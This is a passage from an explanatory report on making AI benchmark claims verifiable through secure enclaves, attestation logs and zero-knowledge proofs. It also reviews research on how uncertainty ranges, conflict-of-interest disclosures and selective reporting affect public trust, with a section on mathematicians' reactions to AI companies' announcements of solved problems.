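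These limits matter more because Google was the cloud provider, owned the model and verified the attestation. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer work together to break it, and normally the cloud provider has no stake in the test. The pilot still gives much better protection than sending questions over an ordinary connection, but an evaluator who distrusts Google would have good reason to insist on another cloud provider next time.

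AVERI's staff also decrypted the model's answers and graded them themselves. An attestation can show that a particular program produced those answers, but not that a person graded them fairly.

Slower computation is no longer the main obstacle on this kind of hardware. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at less than 5%, citing Nvidia's figures, and say that legal agreements and code review took the most effort. The largest models are harder to check this way because they need many chips, and the pilot used only one.

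### Tying a public score to the model people use

Double-blind testing protects secrets, but customers also want to know that the model they use is the one that got the score. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for this. The enclave hashes the model, the test code and the questions, runs the test, and signs a statement linking all three to the score. The statement goes into a public log.

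When a customer uses the model, the model runs in another enclave, which runs it only if its hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that it was produced by the model with that score. This would have exposed Meta's switch of Llama 4 variants on Chatbot Arena. It would also catch honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the design on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. Their enclaves were very slow because they couldn't use graphics chips.

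| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor, compressed model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| The same processor power without an enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Graphics chip without an enclave, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 48 times as much as the graphics chip, mostly because of the slow processor. Newer hardware such as the H100 removes most of this gap. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave, and it scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the full version, although other settings also differed. Customers can't tell from an attestation for a compressed model how well the full model would have done, even if the log accurately records that the compressed model was made from the full one.

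All of this depends on trusting the hardware and the software around it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on chips from several manufacturers, so that readers can rely on the result from whichever manufacturer they trust. This makes the score more credible but also raises the risk of a leak, since a flaw in any one of the chips could expose the secrets.

In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits reports 28 problems, eight of them severe, in a different enclave system, which processes WhatsApp users' private AI requests. In one case, the system loaded some settings after taking the hash of its software. An insider at Meta could have used those settings to run malicious code, and the attestation would still have looked correct. The article also explains the fixes. An attestation covers only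 what the chip measured, so somebody has to check that nothing important is loaded after the measurement.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) gives the example of a benefit for people who earn less than $30,000. An applicant can prove their income is below the limit without disclosing the amount.

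South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to AI evaluations in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The developer commits to its model's weights. It then runs the model on a set of questions and produces a proof that a model with exactly those weights gives the stated score. Software turns the calculation into a list of equations, and the proof shows that all of them hold. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model.

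Unlike an enclave, this method doesn't require trust in a chip manufacturer or cloud provider, only in the mathematics and the software that implements it. Readers still have to check that the statement being proved is the one they care about. In the version by South and colleagues, the questions are public, so a developer could train the model on them and then prove a high score.

Producing the proof takes far more work than running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a system called zkLLM, which took 388 seconds to prove a single run of a model with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. Even for a smaller model, GPT-2 Large, the system in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) needed almost nine minutes to prove 16 tokens on an ordinary processor. Proving can also need a lot of memory. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model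 one layer at a time, but a single attention layer needed more than 128 gigabytes at a width of 512, which is narrower than the smallest GPT-2.

The fastest systems have improved a great deal. *Sable* (2026), published in November, compares several by the time they need per parameter and token. The table converts the paper's figures to a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, though these systems may not have handled a model that large.

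| System | Model tested | Proving time per token at 100 billion parameters | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 3.0 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.05 to 0.08 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | A much larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token | 0.06 seconds | Yes |

The systems ran on different chips and prove slightly different statements, so the table gives only a rough comparison. Sable's graphics chip was much more powerful than zkLLM's.

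At FlashProve's speed, a benchmark of 500 questions with 1,000 tokens each would take about eight hours to prove on one chip, compared with over 17 days using zkLLM. It could therefore soon be practical for developers to prove their scores on short question-and-answer tests. Long tasks are much harder to prove. One attempt at an Epoch AI problem can use a million tokens, which would take 16 hours at FlashProve's speed and longer in practice, because that speed was measured on texts of only 1,024 tokens. Agents also use websites and other software, and a proof about the model doesn't cover what those returned.

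Committing to the weights takes extra time, but the developer does it only once per model. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a developer trained a model, the commitment took roughly two minutes per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model tested.

Checking only part of the calculation is faster. Under a proposal from the study that timed zkLLM, the developer would commit to every intermediate value in a run and then reveal the values along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4. Like a random audit, this check can miss an error elsewhere. It also reveals some of the model's weights, which many developers wouldn't accept.

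### What each method can establish

An outsider who hears about a private result may want to know whether the score is true, whether it came from the released model, and whether the developer left out other runs.

| Method | Is the score true? | Was this the released model? | Were other runs left out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Not shown; the entry only can't change later | Not shown | Not shown, except for missing results of registered plans |
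| Random audit | Probably, if the sampled entries match the evidence | Yes, if the auditor compares the two versions | Only if computing or billing records reveal a gap |
| Secure hardware | Yes, for whatever the enclave calculated, if the hardware and software are sound | Yes, if customers also use the model through an enclave | Partly, if the questions are secret and the enclave logs every run |
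| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, if the proof includes the grading | Yes, if the developer also proves that customers' answers come from the same weights | Not shown |

Even the strongest proof of a score doesn't reveal omitted runs. A developer can run a test 30 times with different random settings, produce a valid zero-knowledge proof for its best score and never mention the others. One remedy is to take the random settings from a public randomness beacon after the developer has committed to the model and the test. The developer then gets only one valid run, unless it changes the model slightly and commits again.

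Keeping test questions secret prevents a developer from trying them privately and keeping only the best score. In the DeepMind pilot, no model had processed the MLCommons questions before, so the result couldn't have been the best of several runs on them. This protection weakens if a developer can have the same evaluator test ten versions of its model and publish only one score.

A public log could expose that too, if the enclave recorded the start of each test as well as its result. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave already publishes an attestation when it starts, before anyone uploads a model. If the log included those attestations with the developer's name, outsiders would see ten tests begin and only one score appear. They would also see when a test was stopped halfway, which is possible in the DeepMind procedure because the party that starts an enclave can turn it off. The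 log would still not include tests the developer ran on its own ordinary computers.

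## Do curated releases earn public trust?

Few people will check an attestation or a zero-knowledge proof. Most readers judge a curated release's credibility by who published it, who vouches for it and how professional it looks. A developer can improve all three without making the release more accurate or complete, so a rise in public trust doesn't show that the developer has earned it.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and no one else. Bernard Madoff's investors, who lost billions to his fraud, would have done better with less trust. Misplaced suspicion also does harm. In a lecture on auditing, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she cites parents who left their children at risk of measles because they wrongly thought the vaccine was more dangerous than the disease.

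O'Neill and Bardrick (2017), in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, judge whether someone deserves trust by that person's honesty, competence and reliability. Ten correct proofs are good evidence of a developer's competence but weak evidence of its honesty about the model, because they don't show what the developer left out.

Publishing more documents doesn't necessarily help, since readers may be unable to find, understand or assess what they need. Simplifying the documents loses information. O'Neill points out that school league tables based on exam passes are easy to read only because they treat marks in every subject as equivalent. Averaging many AI benchmarks into a single score relies on a similar assumption.

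### What opinion polls measure

In a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll that O'Neill cites, 90% of people in the UK said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. She objects that such polls measure attitudes to whole professions, while people usually have to judge a particular person or claim. Someone could tell a pollster that they distrust AI companies and still rightly believe that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU.

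Polls also can't show whether trust is deserved. If people trusted independent experts more than AI companies or governments, that wouldn't show that the experts' safety claims were more accurate. Researchers could learn more by asking people whether they believe a specific claim, such as "this model doesn't help people build weapons", and comparing their answers with outside test results.

O'Neill doubts that more reporting automatically raises trust. In the lecture, she said that polls had shown trust falling over two or three decades of stricter accountability. This is weak evidence that accountability caused the fall, since much else changed over those decades. By 2017 she was writing that polls showed little recent change in trust.

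### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Developers may fear that a margin of error will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people in total, that tested whether stating uncertainty lowers trust. In the first, some people read only that an official report put UK unemployment at 1,484,000. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence explaining that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. All participants then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who wrote the report.

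The table gives the average effects across the four experiments, relative to showing the number alone. Effects are in standard deviations of people's ratings.

| Effect on | Adding a range | Adding a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

If ratings follow a bell curve, a person who saw only the number would trust it more than a person who saw the range about 54% of the time, and more than a person who saw the vaguely worded sentence about 65% of the time. If the warnings had no effect, both figures would be 50%. Vague warnings therefore seem to reduce trust more than precise ones. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but people also didn't notice the uncertainty.

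The researchers repeated the test on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers of a real article about unemployment. Readers who saw a range considered the figure less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians about as much as other readers did. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people, where a range slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source.

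These averages may hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes earlier studies in which giving a range made the source seem honest and competent to 25% to 49% of people, but dishonest or incompetent to 8% to 20%.

A developer would therefore probably lose little trust by publishing "83%, with a margin of 74% to 89%" instead of just "83%". But most of the numbers in these experiments came from officials with no product to sell, and the BBC readers already rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at 5.3 out of 7. Readers might react differently to a company that profits from a high score.

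People also paid little attention to the width of the range. In one experiment, doubling it didn't make the number seem significantly less certain. A developer could therefore seem candid while publishing a range that is much too narrow.

Van der Bles and colleagues tested how people respond to uncertainty about a number, but left to later research how people respond to information about the quality of the evidence behind it. Selection is a problem with the quality of the evidence. If a developer publishes the best of ten runs with a correct margin for a single run, the result looks openly reported, but the margin leaves out the 3 points that selection may have added.

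### Why disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire

Some evaluators now disclose their ties to the companies they test. METR, for example, disclosed that it used the companies' models for free. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that such disclosures can leave people worse off. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full figures.

The researchers asked 147 students to play either advisers or estimators. The advisers examined jars of coins closely and wrote down a suggested value for each. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and made their own estimate. The estimators and some of the advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, but other advisers earned more when it was too high. In one group, the estimators got a note in large bold type about this conflict of interest.

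The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

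Advisers exaggerated more when the estimators knew about the conflict, by about 0.6 standard deviations. Cain suggests that advisers may have raised their suggestions because they expected the estimators to discount them, or because they felt less guilty once the estimators had been warned. The gap between suggestions and estimates grew by about $2.50, but the suggestions rose by $4, and the estimators' errors grew by about 0.8 standard deviations.

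Cain acknowledges a flaw in the experiment. Students tended to undervalue the jars, so an inflated suggestion was sometimes closer to the truth than an honest one. A second study, with 261 people and house prices, largely avoided this problem. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,500 on average. Those who gained from high estimates suggested $236,137 if nobody disclosed this incentive and $255,394 if they had to disclose it by hand.

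An AI evaluator has more to lose than an anonymous student in a laboratory experiment, because it signs its reports and others may repeat its tests. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) note that laboratory experiments on disclosure have produced conflicting results. In some, feedback, penalties and professional norms appeared to reduce the harm. But Cain and Banker argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Evaluators with ties to a company may not realise that those ties affect their reports.

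Readers also don't know how much to discount a report when they learn about a conflict of interest. If METR discloses that it uses a company's models for free, nobody can work out how many points to subtract from a score. Disclosing that a score was the best of ten runs is much more useful, because readers can estimate the size of the bias.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that people discounted biased advice more adequately when they saw it alongside unbiased advice. Developers could apply this by printing an outside evaluator's score next to their own. The comparison would help only if the evaluator were less biased than the developer and both had run the test under the same conditions.

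### Corrections and outside approval

A correction may not undo the effect of an inflated claim. Cain reviews research in which people's beliefs didn't return to their starting point even after the evidence for them was completely discredited. He also describes an unpublished experiment in which 112 students saw suggested answers that were 50% too high or too low before answering questions such as how many people lived in the United States. Some also read a warning that the suggestion came from somebody trying to push their answer in a particular direction.

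Students who saw high suggestions still gave answers about 0.7 standard deviations above those who saw low ones, and the warnings made no significant difference. Readers who first saw GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 might likewise keep overestimating the model after learning about the harness. However, they would also have the model's lower score with the Standard harness, while the students received no better figure.

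Volunteering bad news can help a company's reputation. Cain cites a 2005 finding that managers who disclosed negative news about future earnings seemed more credible, at least in the short term. The finding applies more to a developer that publishes its failures unprompted than to one that deletes a claim after experts object, as OpenAI's Kevin Weil did with his post about Erdős problems.

An outsider's approval can also lead people to trust something false. The energy company Enron overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars before its bankruptcy in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to correct or expose the errors. By 2000, many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises a similar concern, because Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools. Enron is only one case, so it can't show how much an evaluator's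 approval generally changes what people believe.

None of these experiments used AI results. To test curated releases, researchers could show one group ten problems that a model solved, a second group the same ten problems and the number attempted, and a third group a table of all successes and failures. All three groups would then bet on how many of the next 20 problems the model would solve. The best format would be the one that led to the most accurate bets, even if it made people trust the developer less. The first group would probably bet too high, since players in the laboratory experiments were too generous to senders who stayed silent.

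### What 600 mathematicians told the advisory group

AGMAI's consultation in September 2026 gives some evidence of what specialists want. OpenAI had just announced that its model had solved more than 100 open problems, without giving details. AGMAI put a form on its website, asked "the mathematical community" to reply as soon as possible, and received more than 600 responses.

AGMAI reports that a clear plurality supported the recommendations it then published. Many of these, such as the requests for readable papers and thorough citations, would help people understand and use the results but wouldn't make the proofs more likely to be correct. The group wanted companies to credit earlier ideas even if the model had rediscovered them independently, and not to use mathematical results to market their models. A company could therefore lose mathematicians' trust even if it published hundreds of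 correct proofs.

The respondents chose to take part, so their views may differ from those of the profession. Suppose there are 50,000 mathematicians and 20% of them are angry about OpenAI's announcements. If 4% of the angry ones fill in the form but only 0.5% of the others do, AGMAI gets 400 replies from angry mathematicians and 200 from the rest. Angry mathematicians would then make up two-thirds of the respondents but only one-fifth of the profession. More replies collected the same way wouldn't correct this. A random sample of 600 would usually be within about 4 percentage points of the true figure if everyone in it answered.

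The form also asked only about OpenAI's September announcement. Respondents might have answered differently after the October release, when they could read the proofs.

Other groups of mathematicians have given conflicting advice. The Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Its 752 members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. Later in October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) lists "sustained partnerships" with industry among their top recommendations. Neither group is a random sample, so a journalist who consulted only one could easily get the wrong idea of what mathematicians think.

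Two other surveys also relied on people who chose to answer. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed graduate students and postdocs for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* because the public had mostly heard from AI companies and senior mathematicians. Hagen (2026) makes no claim to rigour in *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, but he asks respondents about their place in the profession and the economy, so readers can at least see who is answering.

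### What different audiences can check

| Audience | What they can check | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | How well a released model does their own work | Claims about unreleased models and rare dangers |
| Specialists | Whether a published result in their field is correct and new | The number of attempts and failures |
| Regulators | Whatever the law lets them read | That the developer has disclosed every relevant test |
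| The general public | Who vouches for a claim, and what that person examined | Almost everything else |

Customers depend least on a developer's selection of results because they can test the model themselves. If a company gives a model 50 of its own typical tasks and the model completes 30, its estimated success rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The estimate is rough, but it includes the failures and is based on work the company cares about.

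Specialists can check more than the public can, but they need time and good information. According to Hindustan Times, mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October complained that AI companies were publishing almost impenetrable papers and withholding details of new results. They thought this secrecy made errors more likely and could create an illusion of progress.

Even specialists can struggle to find out what their peers have discovered. In *Slopocalypse*, Peter Woit wrote that posts on X were the only way he had found to follow informed reactions to OpenAI's October release, including reports that some proofs were wrong. He also criticised AGMAI for not judging OpenAI's compliance itself, since he considered the group best placed to do so. The public particularly needs such a judgement because it can't assess the proofs itself.
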